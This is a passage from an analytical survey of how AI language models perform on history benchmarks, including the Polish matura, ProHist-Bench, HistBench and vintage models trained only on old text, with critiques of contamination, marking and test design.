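The test is more informative about where knowledge is thin, since every region gets the same kind of question.

| Region | GPT-4 Turbo | Average of seven models | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2% | 42.1% | 2,178 |
| Central and South Asia | 46.7% | 40.7% | 8,140 |
| North America | 46.3% | 40.4% | 1,915 |
| North Africa and West Asia | 46.1% | 39.5% | 8,525 |
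| East and South-East Asia | 44.7% | 39.4% | 8,432 |
| Europe | 44.4% | 38.9% | 4,828 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% | 36.5% | 1,547 |
| Oceania | 38.0% | 35.5% | 1,012 |

Each of the seven models did worst in either Oceania or sub-Saharan Africa, which fits the idea that models do worst on places that less has been written about. The rest of the table fits this idea badly. Europe comes sixth out of eight regions, although Turchin says the models are much more limited on societies outside North America and Western Europe. Most of the North American questions concern Cahokia before colonisation, so that region's score has little to do with the United States. GPT-4 Turbo got 54.1% on Susiana, in south-western Iran, and 42.2% on Latium, the region around Rome. Its training data must have included far more about Rome, so the amount of text about a place can't be the only thing that affects the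 scores.

GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on the distant past than on recent centuries, with 55.3% on questions about 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7% on those about 1500 to 2000 CE. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models struggle with the complexity of recent periods. Another likely reason is that many early questions are easy. One is whether people between 7800 and 7200 BCE wrote fiction, which anyone can answer who knows that writing came much later. A harder question is whether the British Empire had occupational mobility between 1850 and 1968. The databank's answer is "inferred present", but its note describes steady movement between generations, and many historians would have answered "present". Balanced accuracy stops a model from doing well by answering "absent" every time, but it doesn't make the questions equally hard. So the scores don't show that GPT-4 Turbo knew more about the Neolithic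 than about the nineteenth century.

### The Polish school-leaving examination

A national examination avoids two of these problems, because professional examiners write it and thousands of people sit it. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the 2023, 2024 and 2025 history papers of the Polish *matura*, the examination at the end of secondary school. Each paper has 36 to 39 short questions based on sources such as chronicles, maps, photographs and tables, followed by an essay of at least 600 words, worth 15 of the 60 points.

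The models worked in Polish, saw the images, and answered each short question three times, without worked examples. They wrote on all three essay topics in each paper, whereas a student chooses one. The team applied the official marking scheme, and an experienced *matura* examiner checked the marks.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 96.6%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 96.2%. Human candidates averaged 44.1%. Even GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, never placed below the 94th percentile of candidates.

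Trzoss and colleagues accept that they can't rule out contamination, since the papers and official answers are on the web. They point out that scores vary little from year to year, even though the oldest paper has been online longest. Their results for GPT-4o are a better check, because the model dates from 2024 and can't have been trained on a paper that students first sat in 2025. It scored 84.4% on the 2023 paper, 88.5% on the 2024 paper and 85.4% on the 2025 paper. Human candidates averaged about 45% in both 2023 and 2025, so the later paper was no easier. If GPT-4o had mainly been recalling answers, its score should have dropped in 2025, but it stayed between its scores for the two earlier papers. This is only one model, but it is decent evidence that the high scores are not mainly due to contamination.

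The human average is a weaker comparison than it looks because it describes teenagers, most of whom will never be historians, while the objection to AI is based on a comparison with experienced people. Some of the questions that students found hard also suit models. One of the hardest for students was to explain the phrase "Paris is worth a mass", a remark attributed to Henry IV of France about becoming Catholic to secure his throne. That should be easy for a model trained on a large amount of text. In general, students had most trouble with questions that combined pictures and text, and the models answered those most reliably.

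There was a regional gap here too, with six of the eight models scoring 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history than on world history. xAI's Grok 4, for example, fell from 97.6% to 91.7%. HiBenchLLM, a 2025 test by Mathieu Chartier and colleagues, had already found that models do worse on non-English-speaking countries, including France. Trzoss and colleagues, however, criticise its questions as arbitrary and note that it has no human scores. The gap was negligible for the two best models in the Polish study, which suggests that it shrinks as models improve, at least for a country as well documented as Poland.

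### Two kinds of error

Of 2,688 short answers, 215 scored zero, which is 8%. Trzoss and colleagues read through the failures and found two recurring types.

The first is "source decontextualization", which means treating a source as a report on the world and ignoring who wrote it, when and why. Suppose one text describes a town's wooden church and another describes its stone cathedral. A careless reader assumes that the wooden church came first, but a historian asks who wrote each text and when, because the church may have replaced a cathedral that burned down.

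Their example is question 7 from 2024, the hardest for the models in all three papers. Candidates had to say which of two fragments of a chronicle described the later events. Six of the eight models got it wrong in every run, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got it right. According to Trzoss and colleagues, the others judged the order by comparing what the fragments said and ignored the author's situation. That may be so, but candidates had to justify their answer by "referring to information contained in both fragments". Comparing the contents was therefore at least part of the task, and some of the models may simply have done it badly.

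The second type, "temporal disorientation", means putting things in the wrong period or order. Question 22 from 2025 supplied a treaty and a second source, and asked whether the second source described what happened to the military formation the treaty had established. Models often named the right people and ideas but placed them at the wrong time. American officials made a similar mistake in 1979, when they correctly identified a Soviet brigade in Cuba but were wrong about when it had arrived.

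The clearest case is question 11.2 from 2025, "Determine which of the documents cited in fragments A–C was created first." The models recognised the documents, but most couldn't put them in order. Both Gemini models and Grok 4 got full marks in all three runs. GPT-5.4 got one point in one run, and the other four models scored zero every time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest overall score, got zero on questions 7 and 11.2 in every run, so these errors are probably not slips. An average of 96.6% can mislead because questions of this kind are rare in school examinations but common in a historian's work. Trzoss and colleagues conclude that on the hardest questions models lack the ability to reason within a period, not facts. The evidence suggests this, but it comes from a handful of questions, and a model that can't date a document may just not know the date.

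### Essays on the wrong side

The essays received the highest marks in the study but were the least useful for distinguishing the models. Seven of the eight scored close to 15 out of 15 on every paper, and GPT-4o averaged about 13.5.

Each topic gives a thesis to discuss, and a good candidate should reject some of these theses or accept them only in part. One example is the claim that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. On such topics, the models tended to support the thesis anyway. GPT-5.4 did so in 66.7% of these essays, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 in only 11.1%.

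Agreeing barely affected their marks. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 points, and essays that took the right side averaged 14.69. Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the marking rewards fluent writing over historical thinking. Examiners can reasonably reward students for a well-supported case on either side, because historians disagree about causes and a school essay is partly an exercise in arguing. But this means that the mark can't measure whether the writer weighed the causes correctly.

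A model that always agrees with the thesis gets full marks if examiners don't deduct for agreeing. The car-wash questions had the same weakness before researchers paired them. A fairer test would set each thesis twice, once in a defensible form and once in an indefensible one, and check whether the model changes its position. Until somebody does that, near-perfect essay marks are weak evidence of historical judgement.

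### Why scores fall from one test to another

In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compares five history tests and finds that scores collapse when testers remove questions that models may have seen, when the subject moves from Western to global history, and when models have to write an answer instead of choosing one. Hutchinson takes this to mean that models are good at recognising patterns, but that historical reasoning is beyond even the most capable models of the time. The paper also proposes four dimensions for designing better tests.

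Each of the three drops in score has a plausible cause. Excluding contaminated questions removes marks that a model got without reasoning. Models are trained on less text about most non-Western societies, and much of the writing about them is in languages that make up little of the training data.

Multiple-choice questions are easier than written ones, even when they require the same knowledge. Someone who knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest will score, on average, 60 + 40 × ¼ = 70% with four options, but 60% if they have to write the answers. The options can also remind them of the answer, or look wrong enough to rule out. A drop of ten points or more from multiple choice to written answers can therefore come from the format alone, without any difference in reasoning.

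Comparing different tests also changes several things at once. MMLU's high-school questions are old, public and familiar in content, while the Seshat questions are specialist and global, so the fall from 95.8% to 46% can't be attributed to any one of these differences. The format can't explain the fall, because both tests are multiple-choice. The Polish study separates the causes better because it compares Polish with world history, and short answers with essays, within the same exam papers. Essays, the most open task, got the highest marks in that study. Whether open answers lower a score evidently depends on how strict the marking is.

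Four of the models in the Polish study, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, came out after Hutchinson submitted the paper in November 2025. The verdict that historical reasoning is beyond frontier models looks too strong for the best of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro got full marks in every run on both the chronicle question and the question about the earliest document, which come about as close to testing historical reasoning as school exam questions do. The drop in performance on less familiar content had almost disappeared for the two best models, and contamination doesn't seem to explain the high marks.

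The verdict still holds in a weaker form, because the new models are unreliable in ways that are hard to predict. Each of the other three failed at least one question that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly every time. A school exam is also an easy test of historical reasoning. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* that even the best of 18 models struggled with specialist research questions.

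## Tests of the historian's work with sources

Questions with one correct answer test little of what historians do with sources. For *Historical Problem Solving* (1991), the psychologist Sam Wineburg had eight historians and eight high-school students think aloud as they read documents about the battle of Lexington, where the American Revolutionary War began in 1775. Each side had blamed the other for firing first. Before reading a document, the historians usually checked who had written it, when and why, which Wineburg called sourcing. They also compared the documents with one another (corroboration) and placed them in their time and setting (contextualization). The students tended to read each document from top to bottom for information, as they would a textbook.

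Some of the historians specialised in other periods and knew few details of the Revolution, but they still questioned the documents in this way. The skill is partly separate from knowing the facts, so a test of facts can miss it. The two kinds of error that Trzoss and colleagues found in the Polish examination look like failures of sourcing and contextualization. Two other tests use harder questions written by people trained in history.

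### The Chinese imperial examinations

Gao and colleagues based their test, ProHist-Bench, on the examinations that selected China's officials for over 1,300 years. Six historians wrote 100 questions each, drawing on 125 reference works. The team then discarded questions that were too easy, too subjective or too contested to mark consistently, which left 400. The model has to define a term in 90 of them, set out facts in 150, and compare institutions or argue from evidence in 120. The other 40 require an essay in the style of an examination candidate.

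The historians also wrote 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 for each question. One question is about the *zhujuan*, the red-ink copies that clerks made of candidates' papers. An answer earns three points for explaining that clerks made the copies in red ink, and three more for explaining that they prevented favouritism by the examiners. There are penalties too, such as five points for inventing a source and three for converting an old Chinese date wrongly. (The paper would lose three points itself, because one of its English examples gives the 46th year of the Qianlong reign as 1749. It was 1781.)

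The score is the points earned, minus penalties, as a percentage of the points available, and it can't fall below zero:

S = 100 × max(0, (b − p) / T)

Here b is the number of points earned, p the number deducted and T the total available. Suppose the *zhujuan* question offers 50 points, two for a definition and three for each of 16 facts. A model answers that the *zhujuan* was a copy of a candidate's paper, which clerks wrote out in red ink so that examiners couldn't favour people they knew. That earns 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 points, for a score of 100 × 8/50 = 16. If the model also gets a date conversion wrong, its score falls to 100 × (8 − 3)/50 = 10. If it instead adds eight more facts without a mistake, it earns 32 points and scores 64.

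Gao and colleagues tested 18 models, all released in 2025. With a plain prompt, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 had the highest average in their main table for the first three kinds of question, at 28.14 out of 100. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 26.71 in that table but 29.29 in a more detailed one, so it may have come first. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 14.08 in its "thinking" mode, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 12.99. The models averaged 20.89 on questions the historians labelled general and 8.39 on those labelled hard.

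Some of the errors involved context. *Huishi* became the standard name for the metropolitan examination under the Ming and Qing dynasties, but some models treated it as loosely equivalent to the *shengshi*, an examination of the earlier Tang and Song dynasties. A historian who made this mistake would misread documents that used either word. Models also did worse on the Liao and Jin dynasties, which left fewer texts, than on the Tang, Song and Ming.

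Models scored lowest on what the paper calls viewpoint integration. The best model met 23% of these criteria, and most met between 2% and 12%. Gao and colleagues conclude that models are poor at resolving conflicts between historical records. But they define viewpoint integration as presenting and connecting the views of modern scholars. One question, for example, gives five points for mentioning that Naito Konan argued in the early twentieth century that the examinations changed fundamentally between the Tang and the Song. A model could compare two conflicting chronicles very well and still miss those points because it hadn't heard of Naito. The low scores are also based on only 97 of the test's 10,891 criteria.

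### Short answers and a strict judge

A low score on this test could result from a lack of knowledge or from a short answer. Some of the questions encourage short answers. For example, one includes the instruction to "briefly explain" how searches at the entrance prevented cheating in the Qing dynasty, although answers to factual questions have to meet 26 criteria on average. The model isn't shown the criteria, so it has to estimate how much detail the historians wanted.

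The effect of different prompts suggests that models' answers left out much of the relevant information they had learned. Gao and colleagues also tried a prompt that described the model as a researcher in Chinese history and told it to consider what happened, why, when, where, how and who was involved, and to list competing views where historians disagree. With this prompt, the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rose from 22.79 to 36.10, the highest of any model under any prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score doubled, from 12.99 to 26.01. A prompt can't add facts about the Qing dynasty to a model's weights, so Claude must have already learned much more than its first answers included.

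The best models scored low mainly because their answers left things out. Penalties had little effect, since the judge found the penalised faults in at most about 5% of these models' cases in any category. When Gao and colleagues read individual answers, they found that models often gave a correct general definition but omitted or got wrong details such as the names of particular punishments.

Some evidence also suggests that short answers aren't the whole explanation. If every answer were about the same length, models should do much better on term questions, which have 18 criteria on average, than on reasoning questions, which have 36. But Gemini scored nearly the same on both, 29.57 and 27.53. It may have written longer answers to the reasoning questions, but we can't tell because Gao and colleagues don't analyse length. Telling every model to write 1,500 words would be a simple test. Until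 someone does this, the difference between 28 and 100 is a poor measure of what models don't know about the examinations.

The marking is uncertain too, because the judge was a language model. The team compared six candidate judges with historians on 50 sampled items and chose DeepSeek-R1, whose marks had an average correlation of 0.77 with the historians' marks. That is respectable, but correlation only measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. A judge that gave every answer half the historians' mark would still have a perfect correlation of 1. The test is therefore better at ranking models than at showing how good they are. A version of DeepSeek-R1 was also among the 18 models tested and came second in the main table, with 26.87. The judge may have marked it fairly, but a judge from another company would have removed the doubt about favouritism.

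### Historians with and without books

Unlike the Seshat test, ProHist-Bench includes scores for people who know the field. About 20 history professors and doctoral students took part. Some answers came from memory, and others came from historians who could consult references.

| Who answered | Terms | Facts | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historians with references | 74.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 60.7 |
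| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 35.6 | 39.6 | 27.3 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 31.2 | 36.9 | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Historians from memory | 35.0 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.4 | 15.5 | 21.1 | 19.3 |

The models' scores in this comparison differ from their main scores, probably because the historians answered only some of the questions. Historians working from memory averaged 29.3, which makes a model's score of around 30 look much less poor. The two best models scored higher than the historians overall, mostly because they recalled more facts.

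Historians with references, however, did far better than the models. Gao and colleagues write that models were competitive in reasoning and essays but fell far behind these historians on terms and facts. The table only partly supports this, because the best model scored 33.8 on reasoning, about the same as historians without references but well below the 56.0 that historians scored with them.

The historians presumably reasoned about as well without books as with them, so their score rose from 31 to 56 because they had more facts to work with. Much of what the test counts as reasoning therefore depends on having specialist facts at hand. Organising facts makes up 59% of the criteria, while evidentiary reasoning, or drawing conclusions from cited evidence, makes up under 7%. The scores are weak evidence that models reason worse than a historian who has a library, though they are decent evidence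 that models can't replace one.

A fair comparison would give the models a library too. Gao and colleagues tried retrieval, but it gave no consistent gain. OpenAI's o3 did better with retrieval than with any of the other special prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with it. Giving Gemini 100 passages instead of 10 lowered its score by about two points. The passages came from Chinese Wikipedia, however, and Gao and colleagues blame the lack of a consistent gain on the shortage of good historical material in such collections. An encyclopedia for general readers cannot replace the monographs and archives behind the questions. Giving a model the 125 works that the question writers used would settle the matter, but Gao and colleagues do not report trying this.

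### Writing as a candidate

The 40 essay questions come closest to testing the claim that models can't reason from within a past period. In one, the model has to write as an examination candidate in the Qing dynasty, using the required "eight-legged" form, which has fixed stages in a fixed order. It also has to avoid characters from emperors' names, because a real candidate who wrote one could be disqualified. The test deducts 60 points for using one.

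Models did much better here than on the other questions. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 87.08, and most models met nearly all the criteria for the essay's form. But the results were uneven, and Qwen3-235B, the best model in the main table, scored zero on an essay because it broke the rules on forbidden characters or format.

These were real constraints of the period, and a model that follows them does more than repeat facts about the Qing dynasty. But most of the marks are for style and composition. An essay can follow every rule without showing whether the model understands what a candidate in 1833 believed, or what he could have known about the world outside China. The marking of the Polish essays had a similar weakness.

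### Questions that need specialised tools

The questions in ProHist-Bench are clean text. Real sources are often handwritten, damaged or in a dead language, and historians have to read them before they can interpret them. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces HistBench, a test built around this problem. More than 40 contributors wrote its 414 questions, which are based on sources in 29 languages. Of these questions, 88 include manuscripts and 96 include illustrations or photographs.

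One question about an early Chinese text asks how many vehicles and men a commander named Duo You captured when he attacked the Xianyun. Another gives a land deed from early eighteenth-century New England and asks how a man called Johan Pattukqua was related to the sachem, or chief, who transferred the land, with options including witness, scribe and previous owner. Most of the questions require an exact answer such as a name, place or date, and 108 are multiple-choice.

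The questions have three difficulty levels. Research assistants wrote most of the 166 basic questions, graduate students and early-career researchers wrote most of the 172 intermediate ones, and senior scholars wrote most of the 76 challenging ones. The levels also reflect how rare the source is, how hard it is to read, and how many languages, formats and disciplines the question involves.

Before the final review, the team tried the questions on several models and removed any that more than two models solved without the supporting materials. This keeps the test hard and reduces contamination, but it also makes the scores low by design, so they don't measure what share of a historian's ordinary questions a model could answer.

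Qiu and colleagues also built HistAgent, an agent for historical research. A managing program divides each question into tasks for specialised agents, checks their results and tries again if something is missing. These agents read handwriting, translate, search scholarly literature, transcribe recordings and look for other copies of an image online. For a page in a Western script, for example, HistAgent sends the image to Transkribus, a handwriting-recognition service, and then uses a language model to correct likely errors in the transcription.

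| System | Basic | Intermediate | Challenging | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with web search | 13.9% | 21.5% | 22.4% | 18.6% |
| General research agent using GPT-4o | 16.3% | 23.3% | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| HistAgent using GPT-4o | 28.9% | 23.8% | 32.9% | 27.5% |
| o4-mini-high with web search | 28.9% | 32.0% | 31.6% | 30.7% |
| o3 with web search | 18.1% | 41.3% | 43.4% | 32.4% |

These are the scores for a single attempt. The paper emphasises a higher figure for HistAgent, 36.47%, which counts a question as solved if either of two attempts is right. It then compares this with GPT-4o's single attempt to claim a gain of 17.87 points. On one attempt each, the gain is 27.54 − 18.60 = 8.94 points. (The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* gives a slightly higher single-attempt score for HistAgent, 28.50%.)

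A gain of nine points is still substantial, and the underlying model was the same. Part of GPT-4o's low score must therefore have come from its tools rather than its reasoning. If a model can't read a deed, its answer doesn't show whether it could interpret one. HistAgent also did better on the 56 history questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. It answered 16 of them correctly on the first attempt, against five for GPT-4o with web search.

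But o3, a stronger general model with ordinary web search, did better on HistBench than GPT-4o with all the specialised tools. This matters for the dispute about general competence because nobody had prepared o3 specifically for historical manuscripts. Qiu and colleagues did not run HistAgent on o3, and they leave that test for future work.

The difficulty levels didn't work as intended for models. o3 got 43.4% of the professors' questions right but only 18.1% of the research assistants' questions. The filter may be partly responsible, because models could probably solve many of the ordinary basic questions, and the ones that survived would tend to be about obscure details. One surviving basic question quotes three lines of ancient Greek and asks which papyrus they come from, which few professional historians could answer without looking it up. How hard a question is for people is therefore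 a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. HistBench has no human scores, so we don't know how its contributors would do on one another's questions.

### Reading and choosing documents

Transcription has improved a lot since historians began using language models for it. RISE, a research-support group at the University of Basel, runs the Humanities Data Benchmark and updates it as new models come out. In October 2026 the best scores on ten of its tasks were as follows.

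| Task | Best score out of 100 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing adverts in Fraktur, an old German typeface | 99.1 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
| Correcting damaged data files of book adverts | 98.7 | Kimi K3 |
| Locating adverts on magazine pages | 97.9 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
| Index cards from a British wartime blacklist of companies | 96.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Names, places and signatures in company minutes | 95.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
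| Library catalogue cards | 91.4 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| People, dates and places in Swiss business letters | 89.0 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Transcribing fifteenth-century German manuscripts | 88.4 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Bibliographic details from printed pages | 82.8 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Lists of companies in printed books | 61.2 | Grok 4.6 |

The manuscript result is impressive, since most people who read German couldn't read late medieval handwriting at all. Yet the best model did much worse on printed lists of companies from the twentieth century. Because these lists are printed, the main difficulty is more likely to be working out how they are organised than reading the words. For instance, the model has to tell whether an indented line is a new company or a branch of the one above.

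Newer models aren't always better. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the top score on the blacklist cards, from a run eight months earlier, and GPT-5 was still in third place on the company lists. Some models' scores also vary a great deal between runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 92.0 on the company minutes in one run and 25.4 in another the same week. The runs may have used different settings, but a historian who saw only the second result would think much less of the model.

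Even with perfect transcriptions, somebody has to choose which documents to read. *HistoRAG* (2026) warns that retrieving the passages closest to a question favours periods whose vocabulary matches the historian's. A search for worries about "teenagers" would tend to favour newspapers from the 1940s onwards, because earlier papers used other words for people of that age. The historian might then conclude that nobody had worried about young people before the 1940s.

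*HistoRAG* divides the archive into periods and retrieves passages from each. If a historian wants 100 passages from a century of newspapers, the program could take ten from each decade instead of the 100 closest matches overall. The historian can inspect the selection and the reasons for judging each document relevant before a model writes anything. This seems sensible, because comparing sources doesn't help if the search has already removed the ones that disagree. A test that supplies the documents can't detect this failure.

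### Historians' own trials

Several historians have tried AI models on their own research and reported the results. In January 2025 Benjamin Breen, a historian at the University of California, Santa Cruz, published three case studies with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He qualified the title of his post, *The leading AI models are now good historians*, with the words "in specific domains". Breen had the models transcribe and translate sixteenth-century Italian handwriting and medical recipes from Mexico in the 1770s. He also gave o1 quotations from the philosopher William James about Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, and asked for new interpretations.

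The programmer Simon Willison called the suggestions for interpretation useful. But when Breen asked o1 for its most innovative arguments, he got roughly what a class of graduate students would produce, "high level and well-informed, but predictable". Willison (2025) points out in *The leading AI models are now very good historians* that Breen supplied the original documents in every case, so his results don't conflict with the low closed-book scores on the Seshat questions.

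Breen also describes models as machines for finding the median viewpoint, which is a serious limitation for a historian who wants an original argument. The median view would often be enough for an official who has ten minutes to learn what a 1962 agreement covered, if the model also reported serious disagreement. OER Project (2026), which produces history courses for schools, complains that AI answers rarely contain the "possiblys" and "mights" that historians use to signal conflicts between sources.

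Other trials are about scale. Mark Humphries, who writes a newsletter on AI and historical research, helped a colleague, David Monod, study reviews of vaudeville acts from 1905 to 1925. *Where Do Stochastic Parrots Go When They Die?* describes how they transcribed about 600 issues of *Variety*, some 15,000 pages, and 9,000 pages of theatre managers' reports, then extracted the reviews into a database of about 150,000 records. In *Bottlenecks, Side Quests, and the Calculus of Historical Research*, Blevins (2026) reports returning to tables of mail transit times that had sat on his laptop for fourteen years and working on them with AI for about a month. He thinks individual researchers can now take on projects that once needed hundreds of hours, funding and assistants.

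No benchmark could have shown this, because nobody would write marking criteria for a project that historians had given up on. A case report can also describe a whole piece of work, including how long it took, where the historian had to step in, and whether someone who knows the subject found the result useful or surprising. *HistBench* can be used to check a name or date, but not to judge whether an argument is worth making. For this reason, *Chronos* (2026), which presents an AI assistant for historians, argues that expert historians have to judge historical research and that a single number rarely captures its value.

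Case reports are limited evidence because historians choose tasks that they expect to work, and those who get nothing useful are less likely to write about it. The historian also does much of the difficult work. Breen picked the quotations from James and recognised that the resulting ideas were predictable, so his trial is much stronger evidence about a historian working with a model than about the model alone. Informal experience can also lead people to underestimate AI. *The Agents Are Waking Up*, from Humphries's newsletter, suggests that most people he knows still judge AI by far less capable versions than the best available.

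Sceptics point to skills that neither kind of evidence has covered well. In *Generative AI and the Work of History*, Heppler (2025) argues that models can't read against the grain, which means using a source to learn something its author didn't intend to record. A landlord's complaints about his tenants, for example, may reveal how they resisted him. Heppler also argues that models can't deal with silences, the people and ideas missing from an archive. He points out that a model trained on speeches from Democratic conventions would answer questions about cities or national security differently from one trained on Republican speeches.

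That example shows that one-sided training produces one-sided answers, but the same would be true of a historian who had read only one party's speeches. It doesn't show that a model can't identify what is missing from the documents it is given. Researchers could test this by removing one side's letters from a correspondence and asking the model whose views are missing and how that might affect its conclusions. As with the paired car-wash questions, they would need to compare the results with a second version, the complete correspondence.

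Historians could also make their case reports much more informative by checking a random sample of the output. Suppose Monod compared 200 of the 150,000 vaudeville records with the original pages and found six mistakes. The estimated error rate would be 3%, or about 4,500 records, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%. He would also want to know where the mistakes were. If most came from badly printed issues before 1910, an apparent change in tastes might partly reflect improving print quality.

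## Models trained only on old text, and models asked to speak for the past

Most of the models that researchers have tested on historical sources were trained on text that describes how events turned out. A model trained on a century of books about the First World War can give a sensible account of what a diplomat should have feared in 1913, but that doesn't show it could have reached the same view from what people knew then. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) points out that a modern model that appears to show foresight may just have memorised what happened.

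Telling a modern model to forget what came later is unreliable. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, warn that it works especially badly when the later knowledge is only causally connected to the question. For example, a model advising a shareholder in the summer of 1929 might recommend selling without ever mentioning the crash.

A vintage model avoids the problem because its training text ends at a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and says that such a model has "no posterior knowledge to suppress". Researchers can also run a controlled experiment by training two models in the same way, one on old text and one on modern text, and comparing them. If the model trained on old text produces an idea that nobody had until later, it can't have memorised that idea, provided that no later text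 slipped into its training data.

### talkie and its modern twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, ran this experiment with talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computation.

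The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy. The twin did much better than talkie on tests of knowledge, but many of those questions were about things that didn't exist in 1930. When Levine and colleagues removed those questions, the gap roughly halved.

Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes partly from different subject matter and partly from bad transcription, since software had to read every page from a scan. In their experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The twin is therefore a good but imperfect control, because its text is more legible as well as more recent.

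The team tested whether talkie, a model with no knowledge of digital computers, could learn to program one. They showed it a few example functions in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write new ones. It had 100 attempts at each problem and needed only one to be correct. This rule is generous, because a model that gets a problem right only 2% of the time has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

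Even so, talkie did far worse than its twin. Every correct program from the vintage models was either a single line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

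Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that copies the example with small random changes could also produce the minus sign by chance in 100 attempts. A fairer test would also ask for a function that moves letters ten places forward, so that the model has to change the number but not the sign. The results improved slowly as the team trained larger models. The question is useful in the dispute about general competence because a model can't have learned Python from text written before 1931.

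### Leaks from the future

When a user asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. It also has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. A filter meant to remove documents with anachronistic phrases missed some. Modern books can be catalogued under the wrong date, and old ones can have later introductions or footnotes.

Kocur shows how tedious it is to find such leaks. A check of 3,978 scanned documents from the Internet Archive found 13 from collections of modern editions, none of which the archive's date field had flagged. Searching the text for later years also produces false alarms. In one old encyclopedia, the software had misread 1289 as 1989, and a document from 1908 mentioned a loan due to run until 1968.

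Teaching a vintage model to hold a conversation can introduce more modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie for conversation on examples made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and guides to letter-writing. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers during further training, and an earlier version of talkie answered in modern-style lists after this stage.

Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. The examples that taught it to answer questions could use only words from a particular old document, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens. The models have cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946, so researchers can ask the same question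 of models whose training text ends before an event and models whose text ends after it.

All of these models are weak by present standards. Luo and colleagues report that TypewriterLM scored 43.3% on a set of easy school science questions and talkie scored 55.8%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third of talkie's parameters, scored 77.4%. On a harder set, TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, barely better than guessing among four options.

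Luo and colleagues also checked whether the cutoffs hold, by measuring how unlikely a model finds a description of an event:

surprise = −log₂(P) / n

P is the probability the model gives the description, and n is the description's length in bytes, which in English is about the number of characters. A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ has a surprise of 1.2 bits per byte. Across 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, vintage models' surprise was higher for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for talkie, especially for the 1950s and 1960s. These results are good evidence that the cutoffs mostly work but poor evidence about foresight, because a new word such as "transistor" would raise the surprise even if a model had predicted a similar device.

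How much a leak matters depends on the test. A stray document about the New Deal ruins a test of whether talkie could have predicted Roosevelt's policies, but it makes no difference to the Python test.

### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test at a summit in New Delhi. He suggested training a system on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*, he said a system that could do this would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* reports his view that present systems act as encyclopedic experts and don't generate hypotheses of that calibre. Observer's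 *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) explains that he associates AGI with "true creativity", which in science includes asking the right questions.

Success would be very strong evidence that a model can go beyond its training text, but it would need careful checking. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had predicted that gravity bends light, so a good collection of German physics texts would contain part of the answer. A model might also produce thousands of theories and leave physicists who already know the right one to pick it out. One discovery would not establish general competence either, since the same system might be very bad at running an office or putting two old documents in order.

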